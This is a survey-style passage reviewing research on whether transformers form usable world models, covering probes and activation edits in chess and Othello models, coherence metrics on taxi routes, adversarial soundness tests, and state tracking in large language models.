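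Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on a randomised network. To test whether the model used this board, Karvonen chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that would be legal with the piece gone from 40.5% to 92.0%. A model could achieve much of this gain by avoiding the missing piece. But only 85.4% of the moves made after the edit were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% became legal because the piece had gone, for instance by moving another piece onto its square. Those moves are better evidence that the model was using an altered board. However, the edit also blurred the model's record of nearby pawns.

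Strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating the players' skill helps predict human games but not random ones. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for a probe on a randomised network. Adding a direction for high skill to the larger model's activations raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that the model had been predicting weak moves in these games because the random opening indicated weak players.

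*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) repeated the removal test on another chess model. After edits with a linear probe, the model gave 88.8% of its probability to moves that were legal on the altered board, compared with 41.0% without an edit. Edits with random vectors of the same length left the model's most probable move unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the effect. Edits based on sparse autoencoders hardly improved on the unedited model.

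Davis and colleagues also added activations from six tokens later in the same game to the current ones, and the model then gave only 62% of its probability to moves that were legal on the later board. They conclude that this kind of patch carries too much information. But the model received a mixture of two positions, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary patching, which replaces the current activations.

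More abstract chess concepts require stricter controls. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) tested whether a 270-million-parameter model represents pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing its king. A probe for pins beat all its baselines, and patching along its direction changed the model's evaluation of positions. However, two further controls, including a placebo direction for a broader concept, weakened the case that the effect was specific to pins.

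### One model, several rule sets

Each of these models learned one set of rules, whereas a general language model must handle many kinds of text. Chawla and colleagues trained transformers the size of the Othello models on equal mixtures of two games to see whether a model would keep a separate board for each.

Models trained on a mixture of Othello and a variant mostly used one board representation for both games. In one mixture, the variant's only change was that a move flipped just the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Linear probes trained separately on the two games found nearly the same directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. In the other mixture, a move deleted trapped discs instead of flipping them, and the similarity was about 0.67. In both mixtures, editing the model's internal board for one game worked almost as well with a probe trained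 on the other game as with that game's own probe.

Chawla and colleagues also mixed Othello with a copy that had the same rules but a scrambled vocabulary, so that the token for one square in the first game stood for a different square in the second. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but the best single rotation at each layer raised this to 0.98. The baseline is 0.68, because rotations in 512 dimensions are flexible enough to bring even random sets of directions to that similarity. They then gave the model ordinary Othello moves and applied one fixed rotation to its activations partway through. This produced nearly perfect predictions for the scrambled game at every layer except the last, which suggests that the model had learned the same structure for both games and stored it in a different orientation for each.

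Sharing a board causes difficulties when the same moves are legal in both games but lead to different positions, which happens often with the two flipping rules. The fourth layer's MLP computes which game the model is probably playing, and a single attention head in the fifth layer passes this on. Othello's moves received 0.48 of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in only one of the games. Steering these components changed this share to 0.68 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, while steering the next most important head in the fifth layer had no effect.

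Of 20 million random games played by the deletion rule, only about 19 would still be possible Othello games by the tenth move. On such ambiguous sequences, the model settles on Othello early. Probes read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the deletion-rule board with 67%, as one might expect if training does little to reward tracking a second board that is almost never useful.

### Which tasks lead to a usable state?

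The most promising predictor of an editable state is how much computation the stored variable saves. In Othello and chess, the legal moves depend on the board, which is laborious to reconstruct from the moves, so computing it once and reusing it saves a lot of work. Storing the variable saves less in adjacent Othello without flips, where the colours are just as necessary but easy to look up, and in Rayworld, where recent frames already show most of what the next one will contain. An editable state also requires training data in which the variable changes independently of its surroundings, and colour never varied that way in the checkerboard game.

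A more direct approach is to train a model on the state itself. Gupta, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers to solve Rubik's cubes. The models received the colours of a scrambled cube and predicted the moves of a shortest solution, and some also learned to predict the colours after each move. This extra training made the cube's state easier to decode and the models easier to steer. The steering test was a demanding one that replaced the whole cube's state with another and checked whether the next move suited it.

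Models that represented the cube's state more accurately also gained more from later reinforcement learning. Across 41 models that had received different amounts of state training, the correlation between probe accuracy and this gain was 0.80 for the 2 × 2 × 2 cube and 0.35 for the 3 × 3 × 3 cube. Excluding the models with the lowest probe accuracy raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. Gupta and colleagues give reasons for the exclusion, but a theory linking probe accuracy to the gain should explain those models too. More state training could also have improved other aspects of the models, so the correlation doesn't show that better state representations caused the gain.

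The account based on saved work is still partly an after-the-fact interpretation of the results. The Othello variants and Rayworld also differ in difficulty, and Brodjian and colleagues used only one architecture at one depth. A recurrent network would be a good test because it carries a state forward and can't reread its input. If rereading makes the board unnecessary, a recurrent network should form an editable board in the adjacent game even without flips.

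## Can a model pass these tests and still lack a coherent world model?

The last of the four claims about the lamp was coherence, which requires a model to treat histories alike if they lead to the same state and differently if they don't. Probes and edits don't test this, because neither compares one history with another. Researchers have often relied instead on a test of how rarely a model predicts an illegal move, which can be very easy to pass.

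Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate the problem with a game called cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that hold $n$ discs each, and they continue until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column has room. Now take a model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened so far. It knows nothing about the board, but its predictions are all legal until a column fills up. With $n = 1000$, the share of possible boards that have no full column is

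$$\left(\tfrac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model's next-move predictions are exactly right after every sequence of moves, the model has captured all the rules. But a model can be almost perfect at predicting legal moves and still be nowhere near capturing the rules. In their example, two boards may allow the same moves for the next hundred turns, until a column fills up on one board but not the other.

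### Comparing what can happen next

Telling such boards apart requires looking at longer continuations. The Myhill-Nerode theorem implies that if a finite-state system is described without redundant states, then for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. The *Myhill-Nerode boundary* between states $q_1$ and $q_2$ is the set of sequences that are legal from $q_1$ and become illegal from $q_2$ only at the last move.

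Suppose column 3 has room for five more discs on one board and two on the other, and the other columns have plenty of room on both. The sequence 3, 3, 3 is in the boundary, and so is 3, 1, 3, 3. The sequence 3, 3 isn't, because it is legal on both boards.

A model has boundaries too. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1%. Let $A_M(s)$ be the continuations that the model accepts after history $s$, and $A_W(q)$ the continuations that are legal from state $q$. For histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to $q_1$ and $q_2$, let $B_W$ be the true boundary and $B_M$ the model's. Then

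$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_W \cap (A_M(s_1) \setminus A_M(s_2))|}{|B_W|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_M \cap (A_W(q_1) \setminus A_W(q_2))|}{|B_M|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model recognises, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

The *distinction* metrics average these two scores over pairs of histories that lead to different states. The *compression* metric uses pairs that lead to the same state. The true boundary for these pairs is empty, so a pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both histories and 0 otherwise. The Connect-4 model with equal probabilities treats all histories alike, so it has perfect compression but a distinction recall of 0.

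Nobody can check every continuation, so Vafa and colleagues sample 30 from the model after the first history. The pair of histories fails if the model gives any token in those continuations a probability below 1% after the second history. The test is strict, because even if only one token in a thousand fell below the threshold at random, 30 continuations of 50 tokens would contain at least one such token 78% of the time. A low compression score can therefore come from many small inconsistencies as well as from a badly wrong model of the state.

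### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the metrics to transformers trained on taxi routes. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

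All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and linear probes identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The models did worse on the other metrics. The last three columns show how many routes stayed valid when each turn the model chose had some chance of being replaced by a random legal turn.

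| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours | Valid, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Without detours, at least 96% of each model's routes were valid. When each step had a 1% chance of a detour, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of routes that long would include a detour. The drop was almost that large, which suggests that a single detour usually made the route invalid. A driver with a map could recover from a detour, though some difficulty is to be expected from this model because its training data had no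 examples of drivers going off course.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model. They kept the real intersections, took 6,400 routes from the model and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they instead put random errors into genuine routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Occasional random errors in an otherwise correct map therefore don't explain the model's mistakes.

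### Random games and championship games

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) sets these incoherent maps against the boards found in Othello models. But the same split exists within Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested the original random-game and championship versions of Othello-GPT:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours |
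|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

Both models completed valid games when nobody interfered. The random-game model's near-perfect scores show that a model can do well on these metrics, and are some of the best evidence that this model is coherent. But the scores don't rule out rare errors, because the metrics ignore moves with a probability below 1%. When Cao and colleagues sampled from a similar model's full predictions, it made illegal moves in more than a tenth of its games.

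The reason the championship model did so badly is less clear. The model also had far fewer training games, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. The compression test may also be unfair to a model of human play. Two sequences of moves can lead to the same board but suggest different players, and Karvonen's chess models could tell strong players from weak ones. An ideal predictor would then give the next moves different probabilities, and a poor but legal move might fall below 1% after one sequence but not the other. This doesn't explain the poor results after detours, when the model only had to play legally.

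### Forcing an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by looking only at the move a model would play. Let $W(s)$ be the legal moves after history $s$ and $m(s)$ the model's choice. The model is *sound* if

$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every legal history after which at least one move is possible. A single counterexample is enough to disprove soundness, so they built an adversary to look for one. It plays White against the model. At each turn it considers every legal move and picks the one after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. The adversary itself never breaks the rules.

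They trained 24 chess models on six sets of games, then started 1,000 games against each model from openings in that model's training data. The table covers four of the models trained by ordinary next-token prediction.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Failures against random moves | Failures against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
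| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% | 97.2% |
| 16 million human | 99.9% | 10.7% | about 39% |

None of the 24 models was sound, although failures include wrongly predicting that the game was over. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the adversary forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%.

A 97% failure rate is also roughly what one would expect if the model's errors were rare and scattered at random. The model chose an illegal move in about one in 700 ordinary positions. An adversary that compares about 30 moves per turn examines 700 positions in about 24 turns, and these games lasted about 26 turns on average. The failures disprove soundness, but they aren't evidence that the model loses track of the board in large parts of the game.

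The types of error support this reading. Attempts to move a piece that was blocked or had to stay put because of a check were among the most common, and models trained on random games did especially poorly on king moves. A model can make such errors when it represents the pieces' positions correctly but misapplies the rules. Only an attempt to move a missing piece or an opponent's piece clearly indicates that the model represents the board incorrectly.

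The model trained on human games looks much sounder, although its record in ordinary games is almost identical. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was steering games back towards familiar positions. When they started games with 60 random moves instead of a familiar opening, the model's failure rate against the adversary rose from about 39% to 86%. So even an adversarial test can make a model look sounder than it is if every game starts from a familiar position.

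This may not conflict with the Othello result, where the model trained on random games did far better, because soundness concerns only the model's first choice. A model that has learned to pick one plausible human move may keep making legal moves without knowing which others are allowed, and the compression and distinction metrics would penalise that.

### Does the move predictor ignore the board?

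Balogh and Jelasity draw a stronger conclusion about the inside of these models, namely that in most of them the board read by a probe has no causal role in predicting moves. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's activation vector $x$, which also feeds the output matrix. They then compared two gradients,

$$g_B = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_B, \qquad g_M = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_M,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the probe's error about the board and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the error in predicting the next token. Each gradient points in the direction in which a small change to $x$ would increase that error fastest. If the model predicted moves from the same directions that the probe reads, the two gradients should often be related. Their average cosine similarity was between 0 and 0.034, so they were nearly at right angles.

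Two other results support this. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, an adversary that tried to confuse the probe caused fewer failures (54%) than random moves did (67%). Balogh and Jelasity also trained versions of the models to make the board readable by a linear probe while learning to predict moves. For the same set of games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to essentially 100% but did not improve the model's play, and the adversary still won 97.6% of the time.

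This probably doesn't contradict the successful edits in Othello and in Karvonen's chess models very much, because all of the probes here read the last layer. Edits to the board fail at that layer in Othello models too, and a board left over from an earlier step would produce the same nearly perpendicular gradients. The average could also hide a relationship, since positive and negative similarities cancel out. The probes also labelled pieces as white or black, a choice that misled the first Othello researchers, although it seems to do less harm in chess.

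The experiments show that training a model to display the board in its last layer is a poor way to make it play legally. Showing that the board representation has no causal role would require editing it in the earlier layers of the same models and finding that the moves didn't change.

### Testing what a model learns next

A world model should help with new tasks as well as the original training task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this with an *inductive bias probe*. They retrain the whole model on many small, artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the state, then examine how it extrapolates to new inputs. Ordinary probes read the model's activations instead.

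For a game, each task gives every board a random label of 0 or 1 and shows the model 100 examples. If the model organises histories by board, it should make the same prediction in every task for two histories that lead to the same board (it *respects state*), and unrelated predictions for two that lead to different boards (it *distinguishes state*). Both scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

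The most striking results come from physics. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then retrained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for simple formulas found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same program recovered Newton's law every time when given predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

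Vafa and colleagues gave the model two force measurements from each test system, which should have been enough to determine the masses' contribution even though a small planet's mass barely affects its orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it did no better.

The Othello results are harder to interpret. The last two columns of this table show accuracy on two ordinary tasks that depend on the board: identifying which colour has more discs, and whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half.

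| Transformer | Respects state | Distinguishes state | Majority colour | Top or bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Othello training | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% | 85.5% |
| Trained to predict moves | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% | 96.5% |

Learning Othello made the transformer slightly worse on the inductive bias scores but much better on both tasks. Vafa and colleagues report that a combined score correlates with performance on such tasks across models (correlations range from 0.46 to 0.97), but this comparison is an exception.

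Random labels may be part of the problem, because a model must make unrelated predictions for two boards that differ by one disc. A model that stores the board square by square, as Othello-GPT does, would naturally make similar predictions for them. This could explain a low score for distinguishing states, but not a low score for respecting them.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the model groups boards by their legal moves. The transformer's score for telling two different boards apart was 0.458 when they had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they didn't. Similarly, models retrained to output the whole board often got some discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

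### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure in physics to three choices in how the model was trained.

The first was to turn positions into tokens. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval an unrelated random vector to start with, so it had to learn from the data which intervals were close together. It learned this only roughly, as a linear probe on the vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86, which is too imprecise to calculate distances well. Using the coordinates as inputs solves this.

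The second concerned small errors, which with continuous coordinates build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding a little random noise to the past positions during training made the model much more stable, and it then predicted orbits better than any version with tokens.

The third was how many past positions the model received. If a planet moves under a known force, its last two positions are enough to calculate the next one. When Liu and colleagues gave the model only two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the $R^2$ for the force fell to about 0.9, but the probes recovered the size and shape of the orbit with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The model given 100 positions apparently fits an ellipse to them and continues it. It also made more accurate long-range predictions.

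Liu and colleagues show convincingly that the original result depended on the set-up, but they do not show that their model would pass the test the earlier model failed. They used simpler data, with one planet per system and a sun of fixed mass, and relied on linear probes. They did not repeat the inductive bias test or change the model's activations. In their data the force depends only on the planet's position, so a probe might recover the force from a network that never uses it.

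A model that fits ellipses may still be coherent. Kepler's description assigns the same future to any two histories that lead to the same orbit and position, which is all that coherence requires. It doesn't include the concept of force, but the original task didn't require one. The orbital results therefore don't separate whether a model has a consistent description of its world from whether it has the description that physicists find most useful for other problems.

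### Learning what the next move doesn't need

If training rewards only the next prediction, it is surprising that Othello-GPT represents discs that have no effect on the next move. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify three ways in which training can create a feature at a given point in a game:

- *Direct learning* rewards the feature for improving the next prediction.
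- *Pre-caching* rewards it for improving later predictions, because attention at later positions can read it.
- *Circuit sharing* creates it as a side effect. The network uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation learned where a square matters also runs where it doesn't.

The three contributions add up exactly to the gradient that updates the network. Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello model, used a linear probe to find the direction for each square, and then repeated the training with the same data in the same order. At each step, they measured how far each contribution moved the network towards its final representation of the square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals, in arbitrary units.

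| Contribution | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-caching | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |
| All three | 12.1 to 19.1 | 4.4 to 10.1 |

For squares that don't affect the legal moves, the direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two contributions are positive. The model therefore still learns these squares, but from a weaker training signal. At every layer, probes read them less accurately than squares that do affect the legal moves, and the gap widens with depth.

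This helps to reconcile the two views of Othello-GPT. The model represents the whole board, as the probes indicated, but it represents some squares less reliably at any given moment, which is why it tends to confuse boards with the same legal moves. But the Othello figures only attribute the learning to different sources. Rofin and colleagues directly blocked pre-caching and circuit sharing in two toy tasks, and the features with no current use became much harder to decode.

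### How much coherence is it fair to expect?

Perfect coherence is too strict a standard, because a test that no trained network could pass wouldn't help anyone tell good models from bad ones. Balogh and Jelasity cite theoretical results that no learner can be sure of recovering a language's exact rules from examples alone, even for quite simple languages, although it can in principle learn to produce only valid sequences. Architecture also limits transformers, and *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that they can be unreliable even at tracking a deterministic process with a finite memory.

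But the failures on taxi routes and championship games are far too large to excuse in this way, and some of them depend on the training objective. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue that because a transformer can always attend to earlier tokens, there is no particular pressure for it to condense the past into one consistent summary. They also train the model to predict its own next activation vector $h_{t+1}$ from the current one, $h_t$, and the next token. They prove that if a model does both this and next-token prediction perfectly, $h_t$ must contain everything from the past that is useful for predicting the future.

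Another approach is to train models to predict several tokens at once. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that this makes activations more alike when different routes lead to the same place, but can also teach a model shortcuts that don't exist. If the training data contains the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, a simple model also strengthens the link from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. To discourage this, they trained the model to predict its own future activations. On small street networks, the average similarity between activations for routes with the same goal and next position rose from 0.22 with ordinary training to 0.38, which is still far from identical.

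A fairer standard is to report how often a model is coherent and on which histories. The Othello model trained on random games gave consistent predictions for 98% of pairs of histories that led to the same board, at a threshold of 1%. That is a strong result, though an adversary could still find exceptions.

Behavioural tests can't show whether a model failed because it lost track of the state or because it misapplied a rule. Passing them doesn't show that the model represents the state either, since a large enough lookup table would also pass. Internal tests can locate a representation of the board and show that it affects the next move, but researchers usually report averages over ordinary game histories. Those averages hide rare failures and are weak evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar histories.

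A probe can read the location from the taxi model trained on random walks with 99% accuracy, and the model distinguishes different states almost perfectly, yet it fails the compression test on half the states. The model might store the same location slightly differently after different routes, or it might store the location consistently while the route also affects its later turns. To find out which, a researcher could take two routes to the same corner after which the model behaves differently, and copy only the activations along the location directions from one run into the other. If the difference in behaviour disappeared, it would have come from how the location was stored, but if it remained, the model would be relying on something else about the route.

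## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

The experiments on games had several advantages that ordinary text doesn't offer. A board has a known list of variables, but nobody has such a list for a news story, which might involve who is where, who knows what and what year it is. The rules of a game also determine exactly what should follow from an edit. By contrast, if a researcher changes a language model's record of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, its output should place the tower in Rome, but no program can work out whether it should also name a different architect. Finally, Othello-GPT has a single task, while a general language model uses the same components for many, so an edit meant for one may disturb others.

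Researchers have mostly responded by studying small parts of the world for which they do know the true state.

### Maps of space and time

In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark ran place names through Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same for dates, such as when historical figures died and when films came out. For places around the world, linear probes on the largest model's activations reached an $R^2$ of about 0.9, and nonlinear probes did hardly better. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a country out of the probe's training data, the probe tended to place it in the right direction from other countries but not at the right coordinates.

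Such a map might come from fairly simple statistics. In 2009 Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the rough positions of American cities from how often newspapers mentioned them together. The important baseline is therefore a probe on word counts or simple word vectors.

Even if a map beats this baseline, the model might not use it to produce its answers. A test equivalent to the Othello edits would shift the model's representation of a city along the probe's directions and check whether its answers about the city's neighbours, climate and time zone all change to match the new location.

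### Keeping track of who has what

Short stories allow stronger tests, because a researcher can write two that differ in one respect and patch activations between them. In 2021 Li, Nye and Andreas did this with BART and T5, after fine-tuning them on texts about beakers of coloured liquid. Each text described the beakers, then gave instructions such as to drain one. A linear probe could predict a beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that first described it. They then took two texts in which different beakers were drained, and copied the activations for the beaker drained in the first text into the model's run on the second. This made the model more likely to continue as if both beakers were empty.

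BART and T5 read their input in both directions, so their activations for the first description of a beaker can include information from later instructions. In most current language models, a word's activations depend only on that word and the ones before it, so these models have to keep track of changes in some other way.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, identified one way that Llama-3-70B tracks what characters believe. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and a question follows about what one of them believes a container holds. They proposed that the model labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. In their account, at the end of the prompt the model determines which label it needs, such as "second drink", and then looks back to find the drink with that label.

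They tested this on 80 pairs of stories. In one pair, the first story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so the right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied the final token's activations from the second story into the first after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the story that received the activations. At those layers the activations evidently carried the label "first" and not yet the name of a drink.

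This is an unusually convincing result, because the proposed mechanism predicted a specific answer that simply copying the other story's answer could not explain. But Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model already got right, and these contained only two characters. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that labels based on position are unreliable in longer lists. They designed pairs of prompts for which three possible mechanisms predict different answers. For example, suppose the original prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the other prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. Patching the final token from the second prompt into the first could have these effects:

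| What the activations carry | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Position: "the second person" | jam |
| The name in the question: "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself: "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

In lists of 20, position decided the answer at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour in the middle, where they relied more on the other two mechanisms. A causal model that combined all three had 95% agreement with the language models' predicted probabilities. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Testing only lists of two or three would have given a faithful but seriously incomplete explanation.

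### When the state changes

None of this shows that a model updates a record of the world as a story goes on. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model then had to list the contents of one box.

If the model kept a running record, a probe at the final token should be able to locate every object mentioned. In CodeLlama-13B, linear probes for this were less than 30% accurate, where chance was about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question were nearly 90% accurate, where chance was 50%. The model also did not seem to apply the instructions one after another across its layers, because the box's earlier contents were not easier to read from earlier layers. Tang and colleagues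 conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts all at once, only after the question names a box.

Linear probes can miss information, so the negative result alone is not conclusive. But Tang and colleagues also found a mechanism consistent with it. When an instruction removes an object, the model attaches a tag that suppresses the object's name everywhere, not just for the box it left. This is a poor substitute for tracking what each box holds. If two boxes each held a jar, for example, removing one jar would probably make the model less likely to mention the other. The researchers used the mechanism to predict several kinds of error, confirmed them in the model's answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

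This is very different from Othello-GPT, which represents the whole board after every move. The difference fits the idea that a model stores a state when doing so saves a lot of computation. The box stories name every object and every box, so a model can usually look up what it needs. Tang and colleagues also suspect that naming the objects makes a running record less useful.

Large models can also store information without using it for every task it could serve. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of several characters and trained probes that could learn more than one way of reading a character's trait. Activations at the words describing one character also contained the previous character's trait, and the two traits were stored in almost unrelated directions. The model used this second copy of a trait to compare neighbouring characters or to work out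 who came after whom. It used only the copy at the character's own description to answer questions such as whether anyone in the story was tall, although a linear probe could have read the answer from either copy.

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that this limitation explains why open-weight models were close to chance at questions about sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". Such sentences require a model to connect two people to "food" at the same token. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could answer the questions.

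### Board games in language models

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, by Yuan and Søgaard, makes a more direct comparison by training language models on a board game. It tested seven kinds of model on Othello moves, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, with and without pretraining on ordinary text. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining often slowed learning. After 20,000 random games, GPT-2's error rate was 32.4% with pretraining and 26.8% without it, though Mistral's error rate was lower with pretraining.

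Yuan and Søgaard call their main result "unsupervised grounding" and consider it stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. Their method learns a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's, without using information about which activations come from the same position. In the pairs they report, the similarity between the aligned activations ranged from 73% to 97%.

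These scores show that different networks trained on the same games develop similar activations, but not that the similarity comes from representing the board, because the scores are calculated without the board state. The activations could also be similar because both models represent the latest move or the stage of the game. The models compared had no earlier training on text and had trained on only 20,000 games. At that point, their top predictions on random games were still illegal about 27% to 38% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard also did not edit the activations. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a pretrained language model forms an internal representation of the board and uses it.

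Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, did intervene on pretrained models, though in the much simpler game of tic-tac-toe. They used reinforcement learning to train three models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to choose moves. The trained models found the best move 27% to 76% of the time, compared with at most 8% for models without this training that had to answer in the same format. The prompt described the board, so the models did not have to reconstruct it from a list of moves.

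Most of what Nagar and Tan found inside the models was information already in the prompt, such as whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. Training made the stage of the game more prominent in the middle layers, but threats and symmetries remained weakly represented. Nagar and Tan judged prominence partly from t-SNE plots, which can distort distances, so the sizes of these differences are not very reliable. The models' behaviour also suggested that they hadn't learned the board's symmetry. When a board was rotated or reflected, the models chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words.

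Nagar and Tan also used interventions to trace the models' choice of move to activations in the late layers. But those activations could simply encode the chosen move. To show that the model uses a representation of the board to choose, a researcher would have to change the representation of one square at an earlier layer and get the best move for the altered board.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method for finding the intermediate steps of a computation in a large model without choosing the variables first. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It asks what a small change to the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, gives the answer for one prompt.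 The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts, and over all positions $t$ and all later positions $t'$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

They multiply a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual output step to rank every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same without $J_\ell$. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token. The *J-space* consists of sums of positive multiples of a few such directions, typically up to 25. The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

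The most important experiments swap two concepts. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Let the columns of $V$ be the directions for "spider" and "ant", and let $c = V^{+}h$ be the activation's coordinates along them, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The edit is

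$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two coordinates. If $c$ is (3, 0.5), it becomes (0.5, 3), and everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same. After this edit, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the later layers computed the new answer, and that overlap between the directions for "ant" and "6" was not the only reason the swap worked.

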